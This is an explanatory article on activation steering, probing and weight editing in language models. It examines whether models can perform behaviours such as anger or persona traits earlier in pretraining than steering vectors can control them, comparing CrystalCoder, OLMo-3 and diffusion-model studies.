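# When a Model Can Perform a Behavior Before Internal Interventions Can Control It

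## What is the difference between performing a behavior and being controllable from inside?

A language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Users usually get a behavior out of it by asking, with a prompt such as "answer angrily". Researchers with access to the network's internals can instead leave the prompt alone and change the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, or change the network itself. Prompting and internal changes can start working at different points in training, even though a network that can write an angry reply presumably contains something that makes the reply angry. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their model could express anger in response to a prompt well before adding an "anger vector" had any notable effect, which happened only about 68%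 of the way through training. Judging this result requires knowing what the vector is, where it is added, and what else the researchers could have tried.

### Inside a language model

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector at every token position, computes an update and adds it to the vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added up to that point. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and its residual stream at each position is a vector of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer,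 an output matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

The residual stream is part of the model's activations, which the model recomputes for every text. The weights are numbers that training adjusts over many thousands of small steps, and they don't change while the model answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, so researchers can use a series of checkpoints to run the same test on earlier and later versions of one model.

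Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Further training on dialogues and feedback produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers as an assistant would. This difference is big enough to spoil an experiment. In She and colleagues' comparison, the base model responded to the message "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore" with a notice for a New Zealand band's new album. A fine-tuned version thanked the user for the compliment, which was an odd reply to an insult but still a reply. For this reason, the team gave each checkpoint a short round of dialogue training before trying to steer it. The anger result therefore describes lightly tuned checkpoints, not raw base models.

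### How to build and apply a steering vector

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and c is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength. The later layers receive h′ instead of h.

Everything depends on v. The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on texts that show the behavior and on texts that do not, record h for each (usually at the last token), and subtract the averages:

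v = (mean of h with the behavior) − (mean of h without it)

Another common method is to match each text that shows the behavior with one that does not, subtract the model's activations within each pair, and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which those differences vary most, called the first principal component. She and colleagues built their emotion vectors this way, from pairs of short scenarios such as an unexpected compliment (happiness) and someone cutting in line (anger). PCA does not determine the sign of the direction v, because v and −v fit the data equally well, so the sign has to be chosen separately. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, compares the average positions of the two groups of texts along v and flips v if the texts with the behavior have the lower average.

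A made-up model with only two numbers in its residual stream shows how the recipes can disagree. Call the numbers x and y. Suppose x follows anger and y follows something incidental, like how formal the wording is, and suppose two pairs of texts give these activations:

| Pair | Angry text (x, y) | Calm text (x, y) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (2, 4) |
| B | (4, 1) | (2, 5) | (2, −4) |

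The angry texts average (3.5, 2.5) and the calm ones (1.5, 2.5). Subtracting gives v = (2, 0), which points purely along x, because the swings in y cancel. Now take a neutral prompt with h = (1, 2) and steer with c = 1.5:

h′ = (1, 2) + 1.5·(2, 0) = (4, 2)

The prompt now has the same anger value as the angrier of the two angry texts, and its formality is unchanged. A negative coefficient moves the prompt in the opposite direction, so c = −0.5 gives (0, 2).

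PCA gives a different direction from the same data. The two differences match in x but vary greatly in y, so the direction of greatest variation is (0, 1), the formality axis. Adding it would change how formal the reply is but make it no angrier. The sign check can't fix this, because angry and calm texts both average 2.5 along that axis. With cleaner pairs, whose differences were (1, 0) and (5, 0), PCA and the difference in means would both point along x. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes the general point that when every pair differs by the same vector, the difference in means recovers it exactly, whereas the principal component follows the direction of greatest variance.

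She and colleagues report that early in pretraining the first principal component hardly stood out from the next few, but that it came to dominate later. A weak anger vector from an early checkpoint could therefore mean that the model had no usable direction for anger yet, or that it had one that PCA missed.

The coefficient must be chosen as carefully as the vector, because too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes the text incoherent. When She and colleagues added a happiness vector at strength 40 to the top 11 layers of a chat model, it gave a gushing but readable reply. At strength 60 over 15 layers, the reply became repeated calls to share sunny weather. This kind of loss is the capability cost of an intervention. Good values also differ between models. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) needed a strength of 15 for Gemma 2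 2B, 5 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 1 for Llama 3.2 1B, all small open models.

### Probing and editing

Unlike steering, probing reads the residual stream without changing it. A researcher records activations for texts with known labels and fits a probe, usually a linear classifier, to predict those labels. The classifier multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the products, and classifies the text as "angry" if the total passes a cutoff.

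Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the toy model, a probe that reads only x scores the angry texts 3 and 4 and the calm texts 1 and 2. Every angry text scores higher than every calm one, so the AUC is 1. A probe that reads only y scores the angry texts 4 and 1 and the calm texts 0 and 5. The angry text scores higher in two of the four angry-calm pairs, so the AUC is 0.5.

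A high AUC shows that the activations carry information correlated with the label, but it doesn't show whether the model's output depends on that information. Sometimes the probe has found only what a reader could see in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes probes that seemed to predict whether a model's written conclusions were correct. On a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, outperformed the probes by 12 to 13 points when careful judges supplied the labels. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which readers can easily spot.

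Editing changes weights. Suppose a weight matrix W receives a vector k that stands for the Louvre and returns W·k, from which later layers arrive at "Paris." Someone who wants the model to put the Louvre in Rome first works out an output r that would lead there, then corrects the matrix:

W′ = W + (r − W·k)·kᵀ / (kᵀ·k)

The new matrix returns exactly r for the input k, and returns what it did before for any input at right angles to k. Practical methods refine this to avoid changing the output for inputs that resemble k. A knowledge edit acts on every later prompt, whereas a steering vector acts only while it is being added. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) cites work by Hase and colleagues in which locating a fact inside a model did not predict whether an edit would succeed.

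### Three properties that come apart

Prompted capability is how reliably a model shows a behavior when its prompt asks for the behavior or sets it up. Decodability is how accurately a probe or similar tool can read a behavior or concept from the model's activations. Controllability is how reliably a change to activations or weights produces or removes the behavior without ruining the output. When the change is a steering vector, controllability is called steerability, which researchers often express as the change in behavior per unit of steering coefficient. All three vary by degree, and each can be high when another is low.

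A model can perform some behaviors when prompted that a steering vector can't make it perform. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.1 at imitating public figures when prompted and 51.4 when steered. A general failure of the steering method doesn't explain this gap, because steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting.

Information can also be present in the activations without reaching the output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared in the sample, yet a linear classifier on the model's hidden states ranked it above every wrong answer that was sampled. The researchers had to add the right answer to the list by hand, so this shows recognition, not recall. Still, after 1,000 failures, it is hard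 to say that the model could perform the task.

Good detection also does not guarantee control. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented entities, and a probe separated the two with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. The difference-in-means direction separated them just as well, but adding it as a steering vector made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

In the reverse of the anger case, internal interventions can produce a behavior that prompting does not. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), a small image generator did not learn to draw a woman with a hat on request within 2 million training steps, but changing its internal representations produced such pictures.

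The oddest combination is a behavior that can be steered but not decoded. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models on 12 small tasks, such as giving antonyms or past tenses, and checked whether each model's own output matrix could read the right answer from the unsteered activations at any layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but this readout failed. A small nonlinear probe could read the answer in five of those ten, so neither method could read it in the other five. The threshold for counting steering as successful was also low, at 10% accuracy.

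It is harder to imagine a model performing a behavior when nothing about that behavior can be decoded from its activations. The next token is computed directly from the last layer's activations, so some information about what the model is about to write should be readable there.

### A lag in training and a gap in a finished model

In the anger result, prompting worked at one checkpoint and steering worked only at a later one. The lag is the stretch of training between them, and measuring it requires a series of checkpoints. The public-figures result concerns a single finished model in which prompting works and steering does much worse, which can be established without knowing the model's history.

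Neither claim implies the other. A lag can close, as it did for anger, and leave a finished model that responds to both routes. A gap in a finished model has several possible explanations: control may never have developed, may have been lost in later training, or may have still been developing when training stopped. She and colleagues ran into this problem with sadness, surprise and disgust. Their vectors for these emotions had weak and inconclusive effects at the last checkpoint, which is consistent with either a long lag or a permanent gap.

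The distinction still holds when internal interventions work before prompting does. Park and colleagues also trained generators on simple colored shapes, and internal interventions could produce an unseen combination from about 6,000 steps. Prompting could do so at about 8,000 steps in some runs, which is a lag. Prompting never produced the woman with a hat, which is a gap, at least within the training that the researchers could run.

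### What a failed vector rules out

Every claim that control is late or missing rests on a failed intervention, but one failure doesn't rule out other interventions. If a prompt produces a behavior, some internal change must be able to produce it too. For example, copying all the activations from the prompted run into an unprompted run would make the remaining computation the same. Galeone and colleagues did part of this. They copied the residual stream at layers 20 to 25 from runs in which a model wrote clean JSON, a data format, into runs in which it would have wrapped the JSON in code markers. The markers disappeared 10 times out of 10. "Uncontrollable" therefore has to mean that no change of some simple kind works, and researchers need to specify which kind.

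Even among simple interventions, one vector's failure doesn't show that a behavior is uncontrollable, because another vector may work. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases reached a behavioral score of only 0.156 and also caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four separate probes to the same model reached 0.530. Galeone and colleagues also had better results with a different vector after their difference in means had backfired. They built the new vector from the model's output vocabulary and turned it 15 degrees toward refusal, which raised refusals of subtly invented questions from 13% to 60%.

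Some of these failures have a fixable cause. A probe can use any direction that predicts the label, including directions that hardly affect later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large downstream effect. Steering improved substantially, especially in early and middle layers, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

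The choice of layer also matters. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a PCA direction reliably switched the language a model wrote in, but the layers where it worked best varied across models and language pairs, so a test at one fixed depth could easily miss them. A concept may also have no useful linear direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts that a nonlinear probe could read but a difference in means could not steer, and suggests that nonlinear methods might still steer them. Alternatives catalogued in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) include methods that rotate activations, adapt the strength to the input, or learn the intervention by optimization.

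A convincing negative result therefore needs a wide search, a check that the intervention method works, and a conclusion limited to what was tested. Liu's study meets all three requirements. It concerns medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe detected this pattern with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 configurations from five families of linear steering, and none reliably corrected the errors. The same code did shift refusals, so a bug is an unlikely explanation. Liu's conclusion covers only fixed linear steering of the residual stream, and other kinds of intervention might still work.

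## Does the ability to perform a behavior come before steerability during training?

Two teams tested when steering starts to work during pretraining, each on a model with about 7 billion parameters, and got very different results. She et al. couldn't steer CrystalCoder toward anger until about 68% of the way through pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al. (2026) could steer OLMo-3-7B toward evil, sycophancy and rudeness after only 0.22% of pretraining. Rudeness is fairly similar to anger, so the choice of traits probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

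### Late steering of anger in CrystalCoder

CrystalCoder comes from LLM360, a project that publishes checkpoints from throughout training. The tested checkpoints are 15,000 training steps apart, or about 65 billion tokens at the listed batch size. Each checkpoint received only 260 steps of dialogue training, on no more than about half a million tokens.

The team built their vectors from the model's activations as it read text, so the model never had to write anything angry. ChatGPT wrote 1,500 short scenarios, and for each experiment the team drew 256 pairs at random, using some to build the vector and the rest to test it. One text in each pair named the target emotion, described a situation that would cause it, and ended by asking how intense the emotion was. The other did the same for a different emotion. The team then used PCA to get a vector from the activations on these texts.

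The team steered the model by multiplying each layer's vector by 40 and adding it at the top 10 layers. ChatGPT then rated the emotion in the replies. Every rating prompt included a steered reply from CrystalChat, the fully tuned final model, as an example of a 10. The ratings therefore measure how close a checkpoint came to CrystalChat's steered reply, and a 10 for disgust may be less intense than a 10 for anger.

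Anger ratings stayed flat until about 68% of training and then rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while surprise, disgust and sadness became steerable later and more weakly. The paper doesn't place happiness, the sixth emotion, in either group. This order may partly reflect the fixed steering setting. In sample replies from CrystalChat at strength 40, steering the top seven layers toward anger produced a stream of abuse, but steering the same layers toward happiness or sadness barely changed the reply. Steering toward those two emotions required 11 layers. (The anger samples carry the run label "sadness", apparently by mistake.) If anger needs a smaller intervention than sadness even in the finished model, it will probably seem to become steerable earlier whenever both get the same intervention.

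The team also ran experiments on multiple-choice questions, which have right answers and so don't need a judge. They built vectors from questions paired with correct and incorrect answers, then checked whether adding these vectors improved the model's accuracy. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints. On OBQA, which tests factual knowledge, it began to help 65% of the way through training. It began to help at 90% on RACE, which has questions about a passage, and only at 98% and 99% on the two ARC datasets, which test commonsense reasoning.

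The paper also reports unsteered scores for ARC Challenge, the harder of the two. With 25 worked examples in the prompt, the lightly tuned checkpoints scored 40.5% at 7% of training and 49.4% at the end, while guessing among four options would give about 25%. So the model had some ability to answer these questions long before steering improved its answers. This differs somewhat from a lag for anger, because an anger vector only has to make a polite model do something it can already do when prompted, whereas the ARC vector has to make the model better than it already is. Even if no vector raises a model's score, its answers might be easy to control in other ways, such as making it choose wrong answers.

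The evidence on prompted anger is much thinner. She and colleagues state that the model could express anger before it became steerable, but they don't give the prompts, the number of replies or the score that counted as success, so the length of the lag is unknown. It would be 58 percentage points if prompting started to work at 10% of training, but 8 points if it started at 60%. Eight points is about the spacing between the checkpoints in the paper's accuracy table.

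The evidence that anger steering starts working late also comes from only one model. For Amber, another LLM360 model, the team reports only "Intervention Detector" (ID) scores across training. An ID score is the inner product of a steering vector with the activations from test scenarios, and is meant to measure how clearly the vector picks out the concept. In CrystalCoder, the scores for anger looked like noise before 48% of training and exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers after 68%. Amber showed a similar pattern, which suggests that its vectors also improve during training but doesn't show when it became steerable. By its formula, the ID score would also rise if the activations only grew in magnitude.

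### Early steering of personas in OLMo-3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. They adapted a method for chat models from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about him, for example one about finding his neighbor's lost wallet. For the evil trait, Alex wants to cause suffering in one description and has a strong ethical compass in the opposite one. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations gave 100 prompts per trait.

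GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The team kept only continuations that scored above 50 on both. The vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two opposite descriptions, taken over the words the model had written in the continuations.

The team also used the trait scores to measure prompted capability as a pass rate, the share of prompted continuations that scored at least 50. To measure steering, they sampled 10 continuations of each of 20 different situations with no description of Alex's character, and recorded how much adding the vector raised the average trait score.

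They did this at 17 checkpoints between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens. At 4.2 billion tokens, the model's writing was too incoherent to provide a vector for any trait. At 8.4 billion, the continuations for evil were coherent but not evil. At 12.6 billion, three of the four traits provided vectors, and all three worked. The table's counts of significant effects leave out checkpoints with no vector.

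| Trait | First vector (tokens) | First significant effect (tokens) | Checkpoints with a significant effect | Effect at the end of pretraining (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6 billion | 12.6 billion | 14 of 15 | +16.5 |
| Sycophancy | 12.6 billion | 12.6 billion | 11 of 15 | +16.2 |
| Rudeness | 12.6 billion | 12.6 billion | 15 of 15 | +38.1 |
| Humor | 21.0 billion | 29.4 billion | 7 of 13 | +5.3 |

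The significance tests don't correct for the number of checkpoints, so an isolated significant result could be luck, but luck can't plausibly explain 14 or 15 out of 15. The effects also depend on the vectors' direction, not just their size. At five checkpoints, the team tested random directions of the same size, as well as vectors built from the same continuations with the trait labels shuffled. Both had effects near zero or, for sycophancy, often negative ones, while the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large.

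The steered writing is recognizable even at 21 billion tokens, though it isn't very good. Asked to continue a sentence about Alex dealing with business competitors, the unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them, and that he did so. The judge gave this continuation 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

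Humor became reliably steerable late, and the effect was weak. The model's prompted attempts provided no vector at 12.6 billion or 37.7 billion tokens, and the vector from 21 billion had no significant effect. Only three of the nine vectors up to 1.25 trillion tokens had a significant effect. From 3 trillion, about halfway through pretraining, all of them did, but the largest gain was 8.9 points. The team used a gentler setting for humor than for the other traits, which makes the effect sizes hard to compare. Still, the late onset fits with *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, which tracked internal features across checkpoints and found that most began forming around one point, with more complex patterns emerging later.

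Moskvoretskii and colleagues also took vectors from base checkpoints and added them to the finished instruction-tuned model. They conclude that vectors from very early in pretraining still steer it, but the effects vary a lot. The sycophancy vector taken at 12.6 billion tokens raised the finished model's score by 4.7 points, compared with 7.1 for the vector from the end of pretraining. The early evil vector raised it by only 0.09 points out of 100, which was statistically significant but has no practical importance, while the final base model's vector raised it by 11.3. Rudeness vectors taken before 3 trillion tokens had no significant effect on the finished model. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so training kept part of the early directions but changed them a great deal.

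The team repeated the experiment on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model. Its first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, was already 1.4% of the way through training. The evil and rudeness vectors worked at that checkpoint, adding 10.9 and 22.9 points. Steering for sycophancy first had a significant effect at 630 billion tokens. These results confirm that steering can work early in a second model, but they don't show when it starts to work, which for evil and rudeness must have been before the first checkpoint. Humor was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo-3, even though Apertus, like OLMo-3, rarely produced it when prompted until near the end of training.

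### Vectors from reading and vectors from writing

The results may conflict because the CrystalCoder vectors came from activations recorded while the model read about an emotion, while the OLMo-3 vectors came from activations recorded while the model expressed a trait. Steering is supposed to change what a model writes, so activations recorded during writing seem like a better source of steering vectors. The direction that represents anger in a scenario might do little to make the model's own reply angry. The CrystalCoder texts also named the emotion, so the vectors could partly encode which word had appeared.

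Filtering could matter too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues threw out failed attempts before averaging. The study by She and colleagues used all its pairs, including any that an early checkpoint was too weak to understand, and those pairs would have added noise.

Research on finished models supports the idea that noisy activations make poor steering vectors. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), steering worked better across model families when the activations with and without a behavior were more clearly separated. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that when the activation differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions, steering was more effective and the vector stabilized with fewer examples. Both results are consistent with She and colleagues' explanation that anger must become linearly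 separable before a vector can control it. But they would fit just as well if a usable direction existed earlier and the reading-based recipe missed it.

PCA probably isn't the whole problem. She and colleagues report that difference-in-means vectors can give similar ID scores, although they didn't compare them with PCA vectors when steering. They also found a similar ID pattern for refusal using pairs in a different format.

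Vectors that point in different directions can also work. At the end of OLMo-3's pretraining, Moskvoretskii and colleagues built evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosine similarities between them were all below 0.5, yet the vectors raised evil scores by an average of 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points across the three formats. But all three came from the model's own writing. Neither team built both reading-based and writing-based vectors at the same checkpoint, so their results don't show how much this difference matters.

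### What a steering coefficient of 40 means

The teams also measured steering strength differently. She and colleagues used a coefficient of 40 at every checkpoint. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled the push to the size of the activations:

h′ = h + c·μ·v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the norm (length) of v, so v/‖v‖ has length 1, and μ is the average norm of the residual stream at that layer in the model they are steering. The team used c = 0.5 for three of the traits in OLMo-3, so the vector they added always had half the average norm of the residual stream.

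A coefficient of 40 has no such fixed meaning. PCA normally returns a vector of length 1, so multiplying it by 40 gives a push of length 40. How much this matters depends on the norm of h:

| Norm of h | A push of 40, as a share of the norm | Change in direction, if v is at right angles to h | Coefficient that would match c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 27° | 40 |
| 400 | 10% | 6° | 200 |

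The change in direction matters because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. The same push of 40 could therefore transform the reply at one checkpoint and barely affect it at another.

Norms in the hundreds are realistic. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers an image-and-text model toward fear, reports average norms from about 244 to 391 across three neighboring layers. A push of 40 would be 16% of the smallest and 10% of the largest. In every model tested in *Angular Steering* (2025), norms grew steeply with depth, so a fixed coefficient would also have been a different fraction of the norm at each of CrystalCoder's top 10 layers. Ten pushes of 40 also add up to 400 if they point in the same direction, or to about 126 if they are at right angles to one another. Scaling by the norm has become a common solution. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation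 Steering* (2026) and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also use it to compare different models.

Anger steering could have seemed to start late because a coefficient of 40 was too weak at early checkpoints, but only if CrystalCoder's norms shrank during training. She et al. don't report the norms, but evidence from other models suggests the opposite. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) found that the vectors that layers add to the residual stream grew in the later stages of training. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest single activation in one model series rose by a factor of 1.34 between 5 trillion and 20 trillion training tokens, though a maximum can rise without the overall norm rising. In OLMo-3, norms varied most at early checkpoints.

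If CrystalCoder's norms grew too, then a steering strength of 40 was relatively strongest at the start and may have been too strong. An early checkpoint that produces nonsense won't get a high anger score. Results from Apertus offer some support for this explanation. Steering toward evil at c = 0.5 made its early checkpoints incoherent, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 0.2 for every checkpoint up to 4.2 trillion tokens. Early checkpoints may therefore tolerate less steering even after adjusting for the norm. The drop in CrystalCoder's accuracy on reasoning questions also suggests that steering had an effect at early checkpoints, but not a useful one. However, the example that She and colleagues give of a reply for ChatGPT to rate is a fluent apology, which is hard to explain by overly strong steering, though they don't say which checkpoint wrote it.

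The paper is also unclear about the coefficient. Its methods section gives 40 for all experiments, but its limitations section reports the clearest effect at about 10 for Crystal models and about 3 for Amber. The authors suggest that differences in activation scale might explain the gap between the models, but they did not investigate this.

Even with a well-chosen coefficient, gradual improvement in the steering vector could look like a sudden onset of steerability. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that a concept's expression follows an S-curve as steering gets stronger, with little effect at first and then a steep rise that levels off. Suppose, for example, that the chance of an angry reply is 1/(1 + e^(−20(s − 0.3))), where s is the part of the push in a useful direction. If the vector steadily improves during training and s rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of anger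 goes from 12% to 88%. Doubling the coefficient would double s and make this jump happen earlier in training, as long as the text stayed coherent. The 68% figure therefore depends partly on the coefficient that She and colleagues chose.

### Different standards of success

The two teams also set different standards for what counts as steering. At 12.6 billion tokens, the evil vector added 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, a significant effect. That would be about one point on a 10-point scale, which someone looking at a graph of anger ratings might reasonably describe as no notable effect. A small early effect on anger could easily have gone unnoticed, though the two scales don't convert exactly because CrystalCoder's depends on the final chat model's reply.

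Moskvoretskii and colleagues did more to check their judge. Two people compared pairs of continuations, and each agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 91% of the time. The comparisons were easy because the judge had scored one continuation in each pair below 20 and the other above 70. The team also built vectors using a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and these had cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with the originals. The early onset is therefore unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of one judge.

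The difference in writing task is harder to rule out as an explanation. CrystalCoder had to answer an insult as a chat assistant, while OLMo-3 was continuing a story about Alex. Making a story darker may be easier than making an assistant lose its temper. The early evil vector had a negligible effect on the finished chat model, which fits this idea. But the vector also came from a very different stage of training, and later training may have made the chat model harder to steer toward evil.

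The amount of training text doesn't explain the conflict. OLMo-3's rudeness vector already added 24.5 points at 62.9 billion tokens, slightly less than the gap between neighboring CrystalCoder checkpoints. Something else about CrystalCoder could still be responsible, such as its architecture or its code-heavy training data. Steering worked early in both OLMo-3 and Apertus, which differ in their data and tokenizers, but the same team tested both with the same method. CrystalCoder was tested with a different method, so these results can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

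### How long could the lag be?

For the evil trait in OLMo-3, any lag between prompting and steering was short. Prompting failed to produce the trait at 8.4 billion tokens, but both methods worked at 12.6 billion. The lag was therefore at most 4.2 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of pretraining. The same limit applies to sycophancy and rudeness, for which the model was still incoherent at 8.4 billion tokens.

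However, Moskvoretskii and colleagues' method could not have found steering before prompting, because they needed enough prompted examples of a trait to build its vector. The two onsets therefore match partly because of the design, which would have missed any case like the image generators in which Park and colleagues found control before prompting. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the internal representation may have existed earlier. Taking a vector from a later checkpoint and adding it to an earlier one would have avoided this problem, but they only tested vectors on the same checkpoint or a later one. The reading-based vectors of She and colleagues don't require the model to perform the behavior first, so they could in principle detect early control.

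The order also depends on how often a prompted model must show a trait to count as capable of it. Steering might come first for some traits if the model had to show them in nearly every reply, but prompting would look earlier if one success in a hundred were enough. Building a steering vector takes only some successful examples, and in OLMo-3, vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates could steer as strongly as later ones. She et al. don't give a threshold, so their claim that prompted anger came first can't be compared directly with the pass rates in OLMo-3.

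Of the OLMo-3 results, those for humor come closest to showing that steering lags behind prompting. Prompting produced enough humor to build a vector at 21 billion tokens, but steering had no significant effect until 29.4 billion and wasn't consistent until 3 trillion. However, the model was still bad at humor when prompted, which would have left few examples for building the early vectors, so the delay may only reflect how poorly a vector works when it is built from a few weak examples. To show a lag, researchers would need a trait that the model reliably performs when prompted over a long period of training, while well-tested vectors still fail to produce it. Anger in CrystalCoder might qualify, but She and colleagues' results don't show how reliable the prompted anger was, and they tried only one coefficient across the checkpoints.

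Together, the two studies rule out a long lag between ability and steerability as a general feature of pretraining, because three traits in OLMo-3 became steerable almost as soon as the model could write coherent text about them. Some behaviors in some models may still have a long lag. The studies also show that when steering appears to begin can depend heavily on how researchers build the steering vector, how strongly they apply it and how large an effect they require.

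## Can internal control work before prompting does?

The OLMo-3 experiments could not have found a trait that was steerable before it could be prompted, because their steering vectors came from writing in which prompting had already produced the trait. Park and colleagues avoided this limitation by testing prompts and internal changes separately at a series of checkpoints of small image generators. The internal changes worked about 2,000 training steps before ordinary requests did. However, an unusually strong request worked just as early, so whether internal control came first depends on what counts as a prompt.

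### How an image generator learned a combination it had never seen

The generators were diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Park and colleagues trained them on 32-by-32-pixel images of large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each. They left out small blue circles, so a generator could draw one only by combining what it had learned about "small" and "blue".

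Each request to the generator was a short list of numbers giving the circle's size and the amounts of red, green and blue in its color. An embedding module turned these numbers into a vector h, which the rest of the network used to draw the picture.

The team tracked learning in what they call concept space, a graph with one axis for each concept. They asked each checkpoint for small blue circles and used a separate classifier to identify the color and size of the results. They then plotted the checkpoint at the classifier's average output, with large red at (0, 0) and small blue at (1, 1).

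Generators learned the more visually obvious concept first. When the two sizes differed more clearly than the two colors, a generator prompted for small blue circles first drew small red ones, which were in its training data. As training continued, its path through concept space moved toward small red, then turned sharply toward small blue. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) later reproduced this bent path in a simplified mathematical model, which also predicts that the test loss falls more than once during training.

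Park and colleagues suspected that a generator could already vary color and size independently when its path turned, even though it was still drawing the wrong circles. To check, they compared three ways of getting small blue circles from the checkpoints of five training runs. One was a latent intervention, which resembles steering:

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

Here h_blue and h_large are the parts of h that point in the "blue" and "large" directions, and α and β set how much to add or subtract.

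| Method | What changed | When it began to work | Runs in which it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | Nothing: blue was requested as (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) | About 8,000 steps | Some of the five |
| Latent intervention | More "blue" and less "large" in h | About 6,000 steps | All five |
| Exaggerated prompting | A stronger blue in the request, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) | About 6,000 steps | All five |

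None of the methods worked at checkpoints before the turn, so the generator had probably gained a new ability at around 6,000 steps. If the pushes toward blue were strong enough to turn any circle blue, whatever the generator had learned, they would have worked at those earlier checkpoints too.

The paper divides learning into two phases. The generator first learns to vary the concepts independently, then learns to do so in response to ordinary requests. The paper relates this to cognitive science's distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it in a given situation). A bilingual person who normally speaks one language is competent in the other, but most of their conversations don't show it.

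If the second phase mainly improves how the generator interprets requests, giving an early checkpoint a better embedding module should make it respond to ordinary requests. The team tested this by moving the module from each run's final checkpoint into its earlier checkpoints. In some of the five runs, ordinary requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. In the rest, the transplant didn't help. The two phases may therefore correspond to separate parts of the network in some runs, but not in all.

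### What counts as a prompt?

If prompted capability means what the best available request can produce, then exaggerated prompts count and the generators had no lag. Exaggerated prompts and internal control both began to work at about 6,000 steps, and ordinary requests began to work 2,000 steps later.

The latent intervention was also closely related to the exaggerated prompt. It changed h, the embedded request, and its "blue" direction came from embedding the strongest blue in the table, so it is not very surprising that the two methods started working at the same time. They also had more chances to succeed. The team tried 16 combinations of α and β and five strengths of blue, counting the best of the five, but only one form of the ordinary request. The extra attempts might explain part of the head start, but probably not why some runs never responded to ordinary requests.

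Another experiment shows how much the form of the request can matter. Park and colleagues trained generators on circles and triangles, but no blue triangles, and deleted the word "red" from half of the descriptions of red triangles. This encouraged the generators to treat redness as part of being a triangle. Exaggerated requests for blue triangles reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

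### From colored circles to faces and text

The team also trained generators on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, after removing the photographs of women with hats. The latent intervention began producing such images at about 500,000 steps, but ordinary requests hadn't worked reliably when training ended at 2 million. The delay was much longer than for the circles, but the team compared the intervention only with ordinary requests, so a stronger request might have worked here too. When the team removed smiling women instead, the path through concept space turned as it had for the circles, but the generator hadn't fully learned the combination when training ended.

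These are small image models, and most of the evidence comes from synthetic shapes. The requests they accept are also far less flexible than text prompts. A user of a language model can reword a request, add examples or ask for step-by-step reasoning, and any of these might bring out an ability that the first wording did not.

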